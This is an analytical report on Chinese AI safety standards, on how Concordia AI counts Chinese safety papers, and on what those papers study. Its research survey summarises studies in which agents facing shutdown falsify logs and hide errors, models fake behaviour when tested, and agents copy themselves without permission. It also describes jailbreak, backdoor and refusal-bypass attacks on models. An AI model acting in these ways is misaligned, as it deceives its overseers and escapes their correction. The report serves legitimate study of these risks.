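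WG9, the working group that TC260 set up on 20 March 2026, now has to turn such plans into standards. Besides the vice-chair from CAICT, it has vice-chairs from the national computer emergency response team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre for evaluating information security. At its first meeting, Zhou Bowen, who chairs the group, asked members to anticipate frontier risks and to explore ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. According to Concordia AI, TC260's priorities for 2026 are:

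- the grading of AI applications by security risk
- the maturity of organisations' AI security
- the safety of AI companions and similar services
- agent safety
- guardrails
- data security and personal information

Of the priorities, agents and guardrails bear most directly on loss of control. Guardrails were already listed in the January 2025 plan as a subject for future standards, and 15 months later they had become a priority. The group also had to propose a structured system of AI safety standards. As of April 2026, TC260 had not yet updated its 2025 plan to match Framework 2.0.

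WG9's first visible products are six narrower guidance documents on the safe use of AI in broadcasting, education, finance, health care, emergency management and government. At a meeting in Shanghai on 18 July 2026, members voted on whether to release them for public comment, according to a post on the Chinese portal Sina. Such guidance may well prevent more accidents in the next few years than a standard on self-replication would, but developers can't use it to determine when a model is too dangerous to release.

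Much of what outsiders know about WG9 comes from Concordia AI, which has since joined the group, as it disclosed in its newsletter.

### Agents and the mandatory standard

Standards for agents may be the first in China to include binding rules on a form of loss of control. A chatbot can do harm only through someone who reads its answer, but an agent can delete files, spend money or break into a system without anyone reading its output, so a list of forbidden content doesn't protect against these actions.

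TC260's 90-page report on agents from spring 2026 starts from this difference. It divides an agent's work into perception, planning, memory and action, and identifies 11 threats across the four, with countermeasures for each. Concordia AI found that it deals mostly with near-term problems, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. Some countermeasures go further, including limits on an agent's autonomy and mechanisms that let people intervene. The report proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. A general security framework for agents comes first. Others would cover testing, connections between agents, cooperation among agents and the classification of applications by risk.

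In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry adopted a policy that lists "operational loss of control" among the risks of agents. According to The Standard, developers have to get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour and recovering from it, and users should keep the final decision. Operational loss of control includes cases where an agent misreads an instruction and empties a database, even though its owner can still switch it off. The governance framework describes a different scenario, in which a system resists being switched off. The same safeguards help in both cases until the system learns to get around them.

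In July the Standardization Administration of China approved a project to draft the mandatory standard (plan number 20263116-Q-252). Its title translates as *Basic Safety Requirements for Agent Applications*. According to a telecommunications newspaper article republished on Xinhua's website, the standard would apply to agent products and services for the public. The article lists four risks: information leaks, loss of control over permissions, misuse of tools and deviation from the user's intent. The CAC is in charge, and the lead drafters are China Mobile, CESI and the national computer emergency response team.

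The standard is meant to turn broad safety limits into testable technical requirements and to give regulators a legal basis for supervision, market access and evaluation. If the drafters succeed, it will be stronger than anything in the table above because it will be mandatory.

The agent standard is still only a project. WG9 discussed its progress at the July meeting, and in mid-September Reuters reported only that drafting had begun. The generative AI standard took effect about 17 months after its public draft. At that pace, if a public draft of the agent standard came out in January 2027, the standard would take effect around the middle of 2028, when agents will probably be very different from today's.

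The scope is also limited. A standard for public products may not cover an agent that a developer uses internally, for example to write code or train the next model. But the recursive self-improvement that worries TC260 in Framework 3.0 would happen inside the companies, before any product reaches the public. The risks in the article also do not include biological or chemical weapons. A model that could help make them would come under the standard only if someone offered it as an agent, and even then the standard might cover only its permissions and use of tools.

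### Political control or a base for frontier tests

Critics argue that political requirements dominate these standards and that the word "safety" misleads foreign readers. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) makes this argument, drawing on a report by the Resilience Innovation Lab and the Strategic China Policy Group. In its account, Chinese safety frameworks treat departures from party-approved narratives as a security risk, and providers restrict or remove such content before anyone sees it. HRIC worries that political censorship will come to seem a normal part of AI safety as Chinese models spread abroad.

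The text of the 2025 standard supports much of this. Its list of risks puts incitement to subvert state power first, and threats to national security, interests and image second. The first group has the highest keyword quota. A company must test extensively whether its model will damage the country's image, but need not test whether it will explain how to culture a pathogen. Such an explanation might fall under the catch-all category for content that other laws prohibit, but a company can fill that category's quota of 50 questions with other topics.

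Even so, "content control" would be a more accurate description than "political", because the first group also includes terrorism, violence and pornography, and the other 23 risks cover matters such as discrimination, privacy, defamation and bad medical information. The misleading label "safety" comes partly from translation. The drafters' English title for the standard uses "security", but CSET's translators chose "safety" because they judged the text to be mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage.

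Other observers, such as Kwan Yee Ng, think regulators could use the registration system for frontier risks whenever they wanted to. Training data is the simplest example. Framework 2.0 recommends keeping sensitive material on weapons out of training data, and the 2025 standard already requires companies to screen that data for 29 other kinds of content. The drafters could add weapons material to the screening requirement with one line in an appendix.

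The tests of answers would not transfer so easily, because all 31 risks share one pass mark. If the drafters added biological weapons as a thirty-second risk, with the usual minimum of 20 questions in a bank of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. A model that gave dangerous answers to all ten would lose one percentage point and could still pass, because the pass mark is 90 percent. That tolerance may be reasonable for rude or defamatory answers, but one correct set of instructions for a weapon could lead to a catastrophe. A serious test would need a separate and much stricter limit, questions written by specialists, assessors who try hard to defeat the model's safeguards, and some independence from the company.

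Question banks are the wrong way to test for loss of control, because a model can explain perfectly why it should never copy itself and then do so when it has the tools and a reason. Testers need to put the model in a simulated environment and watch what it does. The 2025 standard does not prepare companies for this kind of work, though the testing standard that TC260 proposes for agents might.

The critics are therefore right about the generative AI standards in force, with the reservation about the word "political". More hopeful observers are right that the administrative system could demand new evidence from companies fairly quickly, but they underestimate how much of the testing would have to be invented. Sheehan and Singer take a similar middle position, expecting content control to remain the top priority but seeing the attention to weapons, open-weight models and loss of control as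 a real attempt to prepare for larger risks.

The draft of the agent standard should be better evidence than any further edition of the framework of whether China will require tests for loss of control. It could require companies to pass a test showing that people can stop an agent that has departed from its task, even when the agent is able to prevent them. China would then have a binding test for one kind of loss of control. If the draft only requires permissions, logs and a user agreement, it will be a useful cybersecurity standard, but there will still be no test for the risks in the framework's preface.

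## Counting Chinese papers on frontier AI safety

The rise from 11 to 26 papers a month comes from a database that Concordia AI compiles. The government numbers national standards, but no authority registers papers on AI safety, so the totals depend on the group's own rules about what to include. Researchers in general also write more papers than they did two years ago, so part of the rise would have happened even if Chinese interest in safety had stayed the same.

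### What goes into the database

Concordia AI's 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* describes a collection of preprints and published papers released between April 2023 and May 2024. Each had to be relevant to frontier AI safety, study frontier models and have a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors".

The rule about models excludes a lot of work. A paper counts only if it studies frontier models, which in practice means mostly large models, such as language models, and AI models for scientific research. An article on how to fool a small image classifier doesn't count, even if its authors and readers regard it as safety research. Concordia AI adopted the rule to get a clearly defined set of papers it could be confident about, and acknowledged that it would miss many relevant papers. The rule particularly affects interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model,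 because researchers often do that work on models well below the frontier.

Concordia AI gives no minimum number or share of Chinese authors for a "substantial contribution" in the report and refers readers to a guide in the database for the full method. The papers and groups it highlights suggest a fairly broad reading of the term. It lists a ByteDance team among the key Chinese safety groups, although researchers based in the United States did the relevant work. It also lists Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company. One of the highlighted papers, on the risks of using language-model agents in science, came from an international team that included a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. "Chinese" therefore seems to cover people at institutions in China, including foreign-owned ones, and overseas employees of Chinese companies.

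Preprints are papers that authors post online before peer review, or without it. AI researchers usually post their work months before a conference or journal publishes it, so a count without preprints would always be out of date. Including them means that some papers in the total may not have been reviewed.

Preprints also change after release. *Evaluation Faking*, a Chinese study of models that behave differently when tested, came out in May 2025, with a revision in 2026, according to *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution about a two-week visit in July 2026. A monthly series should count such a paper once, under its first date. The series can't include research that nobody has posted. At an event in Shanghai, the podcast's host saw a presentation on isolating a model's dangerous abilities so that its developer could switch them off, but later searches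 in English and Chinese found no paper.

Concordia AI sorts the papers into six research directions, which it adapted from the work of Dan Hendrycks, an American safety researcher.

| Direction | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Alignment | controlling what AI systems tend to do and making their actions beneficial to society |
| Robustness | resistance to outside disturbance, such as inputs designed to defeat a model's safeguards |
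| Systemic safety | wider risks involving AI, including cyberattacks and scientific misuse, as well as watermarking and the detection of deepfakes |
| Monitoring: evaluations | detecting hazardous abilities that emerge in a model |
| Monitoring: interpretability | explaining a model's internal behaviour |
| Monitoring: other | topics such as hidden backdoors, and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) |

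These directions are broader than the usual definition of frontier AI safety as work on severe risks. The database counts a method for watermarking AI-generated text as systemic safety, though watermarks are mainly meant to identify where a text came from. Its evaluations category includes a Shanghai AI Lab benchmark that tests models for Chinese values such as harmony as well as for ordinary harmlessness. The database also includes tests for power-seeking and for help with chemical weapons, which fit the narrow definition well. So fewer than 26 papers a month must be about weapons or loss of control.

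### The figures from 2023 to 2026

Concordia AI released the 2026 edition of its report on 14 July 2026, with an interactive website for exploring the database. The edition covers July 2025 to June 2026. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives two of Concordia AI's newer monthly counts, and the host of The Cognitive Revolution took an approximate figure from the website.

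| Months | Papers a month | Kind of figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | 6 | average | 2024 edition |
| November 2023 to April 2024 | nearly 15 | average | 2024 edition |
| about a year to spring 2024 | 11 | average | 2025 edition |
| about a year to spring 2025 | 26 | average | 2025 edition |
| June 2025 | about 36 | single month | EconoTimes |
| April 2026 | 57 | single month | EconoTimes |
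| mid-2026 | 50 to 60 | approximate reading | The Cognitive Revolution |

ZDNet Korea doesn't give exact months for the averages of 11 and 26, so their dates in the table are estimates based on the periods the reports cover.

Counts for single months are less reliable than the averages. If papers appear independently of one another, a month's count has a standard error of about its square root, which is 6 for June 2025 and 7.5 for April 2026. The rise of 21 papers between those months is a little more than twice the combined error of 9.6. Output grew by a factor of about 1.6, but under the same assumption the 95 percent range for the underlying growth runs from just over 1.0 to 2.4. Papers are also less independent than the calculation assumes, since researchers tend to post them around the deadlines of major machine-learning conferences. The reading of 50 to 60 papers a month at least suggests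 that April 2026 was not an outlier.

The podcast's host says China produced "just a couple papers a month" in 2023 and that output has grown more than tenfold since then. Concordia AI's own average for April to October 2023 was 6 papers a month. Growth from 6 to 57 is a factor of 9.5, while growth from 2 to 57 would be a factor of more than 28. The host may have been referring to the first months of 2023, before the 2024 dataset begins, but the published average is the better starting point.

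### Is the baseline 11 or 15?

The number of papers seems to fall between the 2024 and 2025 editions. The 2024 edition gives nearly 15 papers a month for its most recent period, and the 2025 edition starts from 11.

The two editions nearly agree once the 2024 figures are averaged. Seven months at 6 papers and six months at 15 make 132 papers in 13 months, or 10.2 a month. Rounding could explain most of the remaining gap. If the "6" was just under 6.5, the average rises to 10.4, and an average of 10.5 would round to 11. One or two extra papers would make up the difference, and Concordia AI may well have found a few late ones or used slightly different months.

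The growth figure depends on the baseline. An increase from 11 to 26 is a factor of 2.4, while one from 15 to 26 is a factor of 1.7. Tse writes in *China is taking AI safety seriously*, the AI Safety in China newsletter's version of his op-ed, that the volume of papers "has more than doubled over the past year", which is true only with the baseline of 11.

Both baselines are valid. The 11 and the 26 are each averages over roughly a year, so they are natural to compare. But output jumped in the middle of the first year, so the 15 is a better guide to output at the end of that year.

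The two growth factors differ mostly because they cover different lengths of time. The figure of 11 covers 13 months centered on October 2023, the 15 covers six months centered on the start of February 2024, and the 26 covers a period centered on about the start of December 2024. Growth from 11 to 26, a factor of 2.4, therefore took 13.5 months, and growth from 15 to 26, a factor of 1.7, took ten. That is a factor of 2.1 or 1.9 per year, so "about doubled in a year" is a fair description with either baseline.

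Output continued to grow, at an annualized rate of 1.8 times between December 2024 and June 2025 and 1.7 times between June 2025 and April 2026. Percentage growth is slowing slightly, although the number of papers added keeps rising. Output has not grown as fast in percentage terms since the early jump from 6 to 15, which took about half a year.

### Did the method change?

Concordia AI made an earlier change to its methods between the first edition, published in October 2023, and the second. It set a much higher bar for listing a research group as key, and the number of listed groups fell from 13 to 11 while the number of papers rose. The change didn't affect the paper count, but it shows that a new rule can easily reverse an apparent trend.

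The counts give some evidence that the group did not loosen its counting rules for the 2025 edition. If it had applied looser rules to earlier papers too, the first-year average would have been well above 10, but it was 11. If it had loosened the rules only for newer papers, the counts would probably jump where one edition takes over from another. No jump is visible, since a straight-line rise that averages 26 over a year and ends at 36 starts at 16, very close to the 15 reported for early 2024.

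A gradual loosening would leave no such trace and could happen without anyone deciding on it. Llama 2 counted as frontier AI in 2024, but many later models that run on a single graphics card are more capable. A rule that still used Llama 2's level would therefore admit almost any paper about a language model. A compiler who raises the threshold too slowly will count more papers every year.

### How much of the rise is extra interest in safety?

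The main server for AI preprints is arXiv, which also covers physics, mathematics and other sciences. Its operators reported in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. That is growth of about 41 percent a year.

If the number of Chinese safety papers had grown only as fast as arXiv, it would have increased by 48 percent in the 13.5 months between the midpoints of the two periods, from 11 a month to about 16. It actually rose to 26. ArXiv's overall growth therefore accounts for about 5 of the 15 extra papers a month, or about a third of the increase, and does not explain the other 10.

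| Rise in monthly papers | Time between | Expected at arXiv's pace | Share of the rise that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 26 | 13.5 months | 16 | 65% |
| 15 to 26 | 10 months | 20 | 54% |
| 36 to 57 | 10 months | 48 | 43% |
| 6 to 57 | 33 months | 16 | 81% |

The arXiv growth figure covers only the two years from September 2024, so the first, second and last rows assume the same growth rate back to 2023 or early 2024. arXiv probably grew more slowly then, because AI writing tools were less widespread. If so, the table understates how much of the early rise remains after adjusting for arXiv's growth.

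For the third row, the same uncertainty has the opposite effect. Submissions could have doubled in two years by growing 58 percent in the ten months to April 2026 and only 26 percent in the other fourteen. General growth would then explain all of the latest rise. So the evidence that safety research outpaced science in general is good up to mid-2025 and weaker after that.

The growth of arXiv as a whole is also a low benchmark, and it includes fields such as mathematics that have little bearing on how many safety papers Chinese laboratories should produce. Chinese research on large AI models would be a much better comparison, because it would show whether safety's share of the field is growing, but Concordia AI's database contains only the safety papers. If Chinese papers on large models doubled between the two periods, safety papers would have risen from 11 to 22 without any change in their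 share, and only 4 of the 15 extra papers, or 27 percent, would reflect a larger share. If papers on large models grew by a factor of 2.4, safety's share would not have grown at all.

Growth on that scale is quite plausible for a field that took off only after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. So although the doubling of Chinese safety papers is good evidence that China now produces much more of this research, it is poor evidence that Chinese AI researchers have turned towards safety. The increase in output is enough for someone who wants to know whether useful work exists, but Tse's argument that China takes safety seriously depends on something closer to a shift among researchers.

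Another useful comparison would be with the growth in safety papers worldwide. If the worldwide number also doubled in a year, China is part of a general trend and its share of the world's safety research is unchanged. The host of The Cognitive Revolution asked chatbots to estimate American or English-language output and got answers ranging from 50 to a few hundred papers a month. Even if that range is right, it covers only one point in time, so it doesn't show how fast output grew.

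To make either comparison properly, someone would have to apply Concordia AI's rules to papers from every country, or sort a large catalogue of research by topic. Searching for fixed keywords would be easier, but it tends to miss new subfields, and much of the growth in AI safety is in subfields that had hardly begun in 2023. ZDNet Korea reported that Chinese researchers had only recently begun serious work on topics such as aligning superhuman systems and detecting deception.

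### Which way the errors push

Undercounting every month by the same proportion lowers the totals but doesn't change the growth rate, which is affected only if the error gets proportionally larger or smaller over time. The table therefore shows the effects on totals and on growth separately.

| Source of error | Number of papers | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion of work on small models | too low | too high |
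| Older topics newly labelled as safety | too high | too high |
| International co-authors | too high, if each paper counts in full | unclear |
| Several papers from one project | too high as a measure of research | unclear |
| AI-assisted writing | too high as a measure of research | too high |
| Late discoveries and unreleased work | too low | probably too low |
| A compiler that promotes AI safety | probably too high | probably too high |

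If a university group published five papers a year on protecting image classifiers from attack, then switched to language models in 2024, its annual count in Concordia AI's database would rise from zero to five, even though it was still publishing five papers a year on much the same problem. Many groups must have made this kind of switch, because large models became cheaper to study as Chinese companies released their parameters for anyone to download. Their new papers are real frontier safety research, but the people, skills and money behind them were already there. This may be the largest upward bias in the growth figure, and the arXiv comparison doesn't correct for it.

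Calibration and robustness were ordinary topics in machine learning before anyone spoke of frontier AI safety. After the Politburo's study session on AI in April 2025, Chinese researchers had more reason to present such work as safety research. Concordia AI judges relevance itself rather than simply accepting authors' labels, which limits how much relabeling inflates its count. It can't eliminate the problem, because anyone sorting hundreds of papers must rely heavily on titles and abstracts, which authors rewrite first when a term becomes fashionable.

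**Co-authors.** A paper by two researchers in Shanghai and eight in California adds one to the Chinese total if someone judges the Chinese contribution substantial. Fractional counting would add 0.2 instead. Another option is to require that a lead author work in China. Concordia AI could apply this stricter test fairly easily, because it already records each paper's last two or three authors, who have usually guided the research, to identify key groups. Either method would lower the total, but would change the growth rate only if international collaboration has become more or less common. It could have become either, since American restrictions discourage it while Chinese safety researchers have been making more contacts abroad.

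One project can produce several papers. The podcast's host mentions a Chinese group that published *When Alignment Fails*, on attacks against the models that control robots, in November 2025 and *STRONG-VLA*, on a defence against such attacks, in April 2026. Two papers are reasonable here, since each has its own result, but a count would also include two papers if a group split one result between them.

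**AI-assisted writing.** In October 2026, arXiv's operators limited each submitter to two papers a month. They called the cap a stopgap in response to AI and said moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Language models can help with code and experiments as well as writing, so a paper in 2026 may represent less human work than one in 2023. This happens in every field, so dividing by arXiv's growth removes much of the effect, but probably not all of it. AI researchers are likely to have adopted the tools earlier and more thoroughly than most scientists, and researchers who are not native English speakers gain more from help with writing in English. The cap may also affect the counts from October 2026 onwards, although a laboratory with many students can spread its submissions among them.

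The compilers inevitably miss some papers at first, especially recent ones with few citations. As they find these papers, they add them to later editions. The counts for the latest months in any edition are therefore slightly too low compared with earlier months, and growth looks slower than it was. The count also leaves out safety research that companies never release. This omission lowers the total, but it affects measured growth only if companies have become more or less willing to publish.

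Concordia AI compiles the count, and a high and rising number of Chinese papers helps its case abroad. This creates a temptation to include borderline papers, which are common because the definition includes the words "relevant" and "substantial". However, the rule about small models excludes many papers that a group seeking the highest possible total would have kept.

Concordia AI's partnership with Shanghai AI Lab is a more specific worry, but favouritism towards the lab could not have produced a doubling. The lab accounts for roughly one in ten papers in the database, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Without those papers, a month with 57 papers would still have about 51.

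The sorting may have become more lenient over time, which could have contributed to the growth in the count. Outsiders could test this easily because the list of papers for 2023 and 2024 is public. Two people with no stake in the result could take a hundred papers from that list and a hundred from 2026, remove the dates and authors' names, and apply the 2024 rules to all of them. If about the same share of both samples passes, the growth holds up under the 2024 rules. If far fewer of the 2026 papers pass, part of the growth comes from more lenient sorting.

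## What the papers study and how their quality is judged

Chinese papers on frontier AI safety have changed in subject as well as in number. Alignment was the most common subject in 2024, when few researchers studied the internal workings of large models. In 2025 more of them wrote about those internal workings, deception and supervising systems more capable than people. In early 2026 many turned to AI agents. It is harder to tell how good this work is or whether anyone uses it.

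### From alignment to agents

In *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI found that alignment was the most popular of its six research directions in the year to spring 2024. Earlier alignment work had mostly refined reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the ratings guide its training. By 2024 researchers were asking broader questions. A Tianjin University group studied whether developers can control a model's values across languages, and a Fudan University group tried to make agents adapt to social norms. Robustness was also a strong area. Researchers from Tsinghua University and the company RealAI used images to attack Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V, and a team from Peking University and WeChat planted backdoors in shopping agents.

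Interpretability work was much rarer, partly because the database leaves out work on small models. The 2024 report highlights two projects. Peking University researchers recovered information about beliefs from a language model's internal activity, which suggested that the model could, to some extent, track what others think. Ma Yi's team at the University of Hong Kong was trying to build a fully mathematically interpretable relative of the transformer, the standard design for language models.

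By early 2025 some groups were working on superalignment, the problem of aligning systems whose work people can't reliably judge. Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Xiaohongshu, a social media company, asked people to judge a critique of an answer, or a critique of that critique, instead of the answer itself. Concordia AI reports that people often found this easier and were more accurate. But the method needs models that can criticise their own work, and current models did this poorly. Alibaba's DAMO Academy had two strong models debate each other so that a weaker model could learn from the debate how to supervise a stronger one.

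Work on deception followed that spring. A team from Peking University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology trained a model to check its own reasoning for signs of deception, and rewarded it for reasoning honestly. According to Concordia AI, deceptive behaviour fell by 43.8 percent on a benchmark covering five kinds of deception. But the researchers wrote the benchmark themselves, and the reward could also teach a model to write reasoning that only looks honest. For *Evaluation Faking*, a Fudan team gave models scenarios that hinted they were being tested, and read the models' reasoning to see whether they noticed. More capable models were more likely to change their behaviour, so safety tests may become less reliable as models improve.

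Five issues of Concordia AI's newsletter give a rough idea of the later move towards agents. The four from 2025 list 31 papers, about six of them on agents and at least nine on models' internal workings. The spring 2026 issue lists 12, five of them on agents. The rise in the share on agents, from about 19 to 42 percent, probably overstates the change, because the editors picked those five in response to growing Chinese interest in agent security. However, they were choosing from what they called a "flood" of such papers, and the craze for the agent OpenClaw had produced more. According to Concordia AI, Tsinghua and Ant Group proposed a five-layer security framework for OpenClaw, and the Beijing AI Safety Institute wrote a tool for auditing it.

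### Who writes the papers

Concordia AI calls a research group "key" if at least one of its members is among the last two or three authors, usually the senior ones, on three or more papers in a year. In 2024, 11 groups qualified. Since the previous October, Concordia had dropped five groups that had published too little relevant work, merged two at Tsinghua and added four. At least seven groups were at universities, with two each at Tsinghua, Peking and Shanghai Jiao Tong and one at Fudan. ByteDance and Microsoft had one each, and Shanghai AI Lab was the state-backed member of the list.

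The three-paper threshold makes it hard to compare the number of key groups over time. When Chinese institutions published 11 papers a month, three a year was a fair sign of commitment. The count for April 2026 was 57, and raising the threshold in proportion would put it at about 15 a year. If it stays at three, the list will grow even if no new group takes up the subject, because groups already working on it are publishing more. The threshold also favours large laboratories, where a professor's name may come last on many students' papers.

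ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* puts Shanghai AI Lab's share at one paper in ten. If that share also held in November 2025, the lab had taken part in about 70 of the more than 700 papers collected by then. The lab has a programme for safe and trustworthy AI and released a safety platform called Shu'an in 2026, but it also develops the InternLM family of models. Its share is higher in Concordia AI's newsletters than in the database, at nine of the 43 papers named in the five issues, or 21 percent. The lab may do more of the work that interests frontier safety specialists, but it is also Concordia AI's partner. A foreign reader who relies on the newsletter will overestimate the lab's share of the research.

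Companies took part in eight of the 43 papers, usually with a university or state laboratory. Only Alibaba's debate study came from a company alone. The host of The Cognitive Revolution had a similar impression after his visit, that universities produce most Chinese safety research. This helps explain why so many papers propose a method and test it on public benchmarks, which a professor and a few students can do without access to a company's unreleased models.

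### Dangerous proteins

Protein models generate sequences of amino acids much as language models generate text. Biologists want to use them to design medicines and enzymes, but they could also produce a toxin or part of a virus.

*SafeProtein* (2025), by researchers at Peking, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Zhejiang, Stanford and Princeton universities, tests how easily protein models can be made to produce harmful proteins despite safety filters. The team collected 429 toxins and viral proteins that experiments had confirmed to be harmful, then tried to get models including ESM3 and DPLM2 to regenerate their sequences or structures. Concordia AI reports that the attacks succeeded up to 70 percent of the time. However, scientists already know these proteins, and someone who can look up a toxin's sequence gains little from a model that reproduces it. A harmful protein that no screening list contains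 is a more serious danger, which a benchmark of known proteins can measure only indirectly.

A Zhejiang University team tried to make such models safer. They built a database that links harmful and harmless proteins through their biological properties, and used it to train models to prefer the harmless ones. They tested the method on ProtGPT2, ProGen2 and InstructProtein and found that the models became safer and kept their useful abilities. But the models can only learn from the database about the kinds of harm it records, so they might still generate an unfamiliar toxin. Running the *SafeProtein* attacks on the retrained models would be a good next test, because a different team designed those attacks.

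### Defences that survive retraining

Chinese companies release many open-weight models, and anyone who downloads one can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Researchers at South China University of Technology propose a defence in *Self-Degraded Defense* (2025). Developers train the model to give harmless but irrelevant answers to harmful requests, rather than to refuse them as is usual. A request for bomb-making instructions might produce a recipe for coffee. If an attacker then retrains the model on harmful answers, it loses its general ability to follow instructions, which leaves it of little use to the attacker.

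Concordia AI reports that the method did better than other defences on several benchmarks. The benchmarks don't measure what a patient attacker could do next. Someone who has broken the model might restore its general ability with ordinary training data, which is easy to find. The defence would still make an attack more expensive, which could be enough to stop a criminal with one graphics card. A state or a large company could probably afford the extra training.

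Another approach is unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model so that attackers cannot extract it. In spring 2025 a team led from the Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus published a method that locks the neurons linked to useful knowledge, then trains the model to get worse at producing harmful answers. They reported that safety improved three- to fourfold while overall usefulness fell by only about 0.15 percent. But according to Concordia AI, researchers at Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Carnegie Mellon University found the same spring that many existing methods only suppress knowledge, which returns after a little retraining. A good score immediately after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

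Peking and Tsinghua researchers addressed this problem a few months later. Their method changes the model's internal calculations with a mathematical operation that cannot be reversed. They tested it on school science subjects and on hazardous knowledge, and it did better than the alternatives. They also claim that retraining cannot restore the knowledge. Independent researchers need to test that claim, because an attacker can always try to teach a model the missing material from new data.

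### Warning signals inside a model

Researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University studied whether models that handle both images and text detect unsafe requests before answering them. They examined the models' attention heads, the components that determine which parts of the input a model draws on, and found that some responded strongly to unsafe prompts. They used these "safety heads" to build a detector that flags malicious requests before the model generates anything. According to Concordia AI, the detector cut the success rate of attacks from 80 percent to under 5 percent, and the model remained useful for normal prompts.

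The detector makes practical use of interpretability and needs little extra computation because the model has already done most of the necessary calculation. It works best when attackers cannot see it, because with an open-weight model they can find the same heads and search for prompts that don't activate them. Attackers could also use other knowledge of this kind. Researchers at the City University of Hong Kong, the Harbin Institute of Technology and Microsoft found that a model's refusals depend mainly on one direction in its internal activity, with smaller directions for related behaviour such as role-play, and that someone could use these directions to get around its safeguards.

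### Agents under pressure

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), researchers at Shanghai AI Lab tested whether agents would copy themselves without being told to. They put 21 language models in two simulated situations, one where a sudden rise in load gave the agent a reason to make extra copies and one where its own computing resources were shrinking. They divided replication into four steps: recognising a need to act, forming the intention to replicate, making the copy and checking that it achieves its purpose. Concordia AI reports that over half the models showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication".

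A human administrator might also start extra copies of a program during a surge, so the intention need not be sinister. The danger is an agent doing this without permission or limit. The study also gives each model a reason and the means to do this, which an ordinary deployment may not.

*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026), by researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile, has a similar limitation, because the agents it tested could complete their tasks only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten frontier models tested misbehaved more than 65 percent of the time. According to Concordia AI, the two main triggers were facing shutdown, which led agents to falsify logs and hide errors, and serving a particular client, which led them to bend rules in the client's favour.

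The 65 percent rate applies only when such a dilemma arises. If one task in a thousand creates one, an agent with that rate would misbehave in about 650 of every million tasks. That would matter a great deal for a widely used product, but nobody can work out the actual number without knowing how common the dilemmas are.

The study also found that stronger reasoning did not reduce misbehaviour but shifted it from strategic deception to open rule-breaking, which the agents justified in their reasoning. Other Chinese teams have found a similar pattern. *Nuclear Deployed* (2025), co-written by Tsinghua researchers, tested 12 models in 14,400 simulated decisions and found that those with stronger reasoning often took greater risks. *AutoControl Arena* (2026), by Fudan researchers, found that weaker agents did harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised what they were doing. These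 results all come from artificial scenarios, but they give little reason to expect that better models will be safer without further work.

An agent's willingness to do harm matters less if it lacks the ability. *PACEbench* (2025), by Shanghai AI Lab and two partners, tests that ability by having models attack simulated networks with several machines, uncertain targets and working defences. The seven models tested solved some simple tasks but did much worse on complex networks, and none got past a real defence such as a web application firewall. According to Concordia AI, the researchers concluded that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks. That conclusion seems to have become outdated quickly, since TC260 warned about AI-assisted attacks in Framework 3.0 less than a year later. The benchmark remains useful because researchers can run it on newer models.

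### Prizes, rankings and peer review

Concordia AI judged quality by the senior authors' records. It checked whether they had reported a best-paper award or nomination from one of nine leading machine-learning conferences, and whether a citation-based Stanford ranking placed them in the top 2 percent of scientists in their field. *The State of AI Safety in China* found that eight of the 11 key groups had at least one author with one of these honours. Six groups had the award or nomination and seven had the ranking, so five had both. Concordia AI concluded that these groups were likely to produce high-quality safety work.

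However, the citation data ran only to the end of 2022, and the earliest papers in the safety database date from April 2023, so citations of those papers could not have affected the ranking. Awards from any point in an author's career counted, whatever the subject, so a prize for work on recognising objects in photographs would count as much as one for work on deception. Concordia AI acknowledges that both measures are incomplete and lag behind, and presents them as predictors of future work.

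Older prizes have some value as predictors, because someone who has designed careful experiments in one area will probably do so in another. But safety research also requires judgement about which dangers matter and how an attacker would respond, and older prizes are little evidence of that judgement. The same report highlights work on decoding beliefs by Peking University's Computer Vision and Digital Art Lab, which was not among the eight groups with honours.

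The count also favours large groups, since one distinguished member is enough to qualify. If each senior researcher had a one-in-five chance of holding either honour, a group with one senior researcher would have a 20 percent chance of qualifying, and a group with five would have a 67 percent chance, even if its members were no better.

Acceptance by a conference is a more direct measure because reviewers read the paper itself, but most of the studies in Concordia AI's newsletters appear there as preprints, so this measure is often not yet available. Reviewers also mainly judge whether a paper is new and technically sound, and a paper can pass on both counts while proposing a defence that fails against a determined attacker. Selection by safety specialists is a closer measure of a paper's value for safety. For example, the Center for AI Safety, an American organisation, put a paper on unlearning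 by ByteDance's Responsible AI team on its list of the best machine-learning safety papers of 2023. However, a list like this doesn't show how good the hundreds of papers left off it are.

Originality is also hard to judge from a list of honours. The host of The Cognitive Revolution thought many Chinese papers were close counterparts of Western ones. At the opening of a safety research hub at Tsinghua in July 2026, speakers showed the logos of Apollo Research, METR and other Western evaluators as inspiration. According to Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, Shanghai AI Lab's roughly 100-page assessment of about 20 Chinese and Western models reached findings similar to those of Western researchers. Such work is not very original, but it is valuable when a separate team gets the same answer with different models. The best evidence of the quality of the defences described here would be published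 results from outside teams that attacked them, which the work on reversible unlearning began to provide.

### Do developers use the methods?

There is little public evidence that developers have built these methods into their models. Researchers at some companies, including Alibaba, write safety papers, but this does not show that the companies' product teams adopted the ideas. In spring 2025 Alibaba described its own alignment measures, attack testing and content screening, according to AI Safety in China. That description doesn't establish that these safeguards came from published Chinese research.

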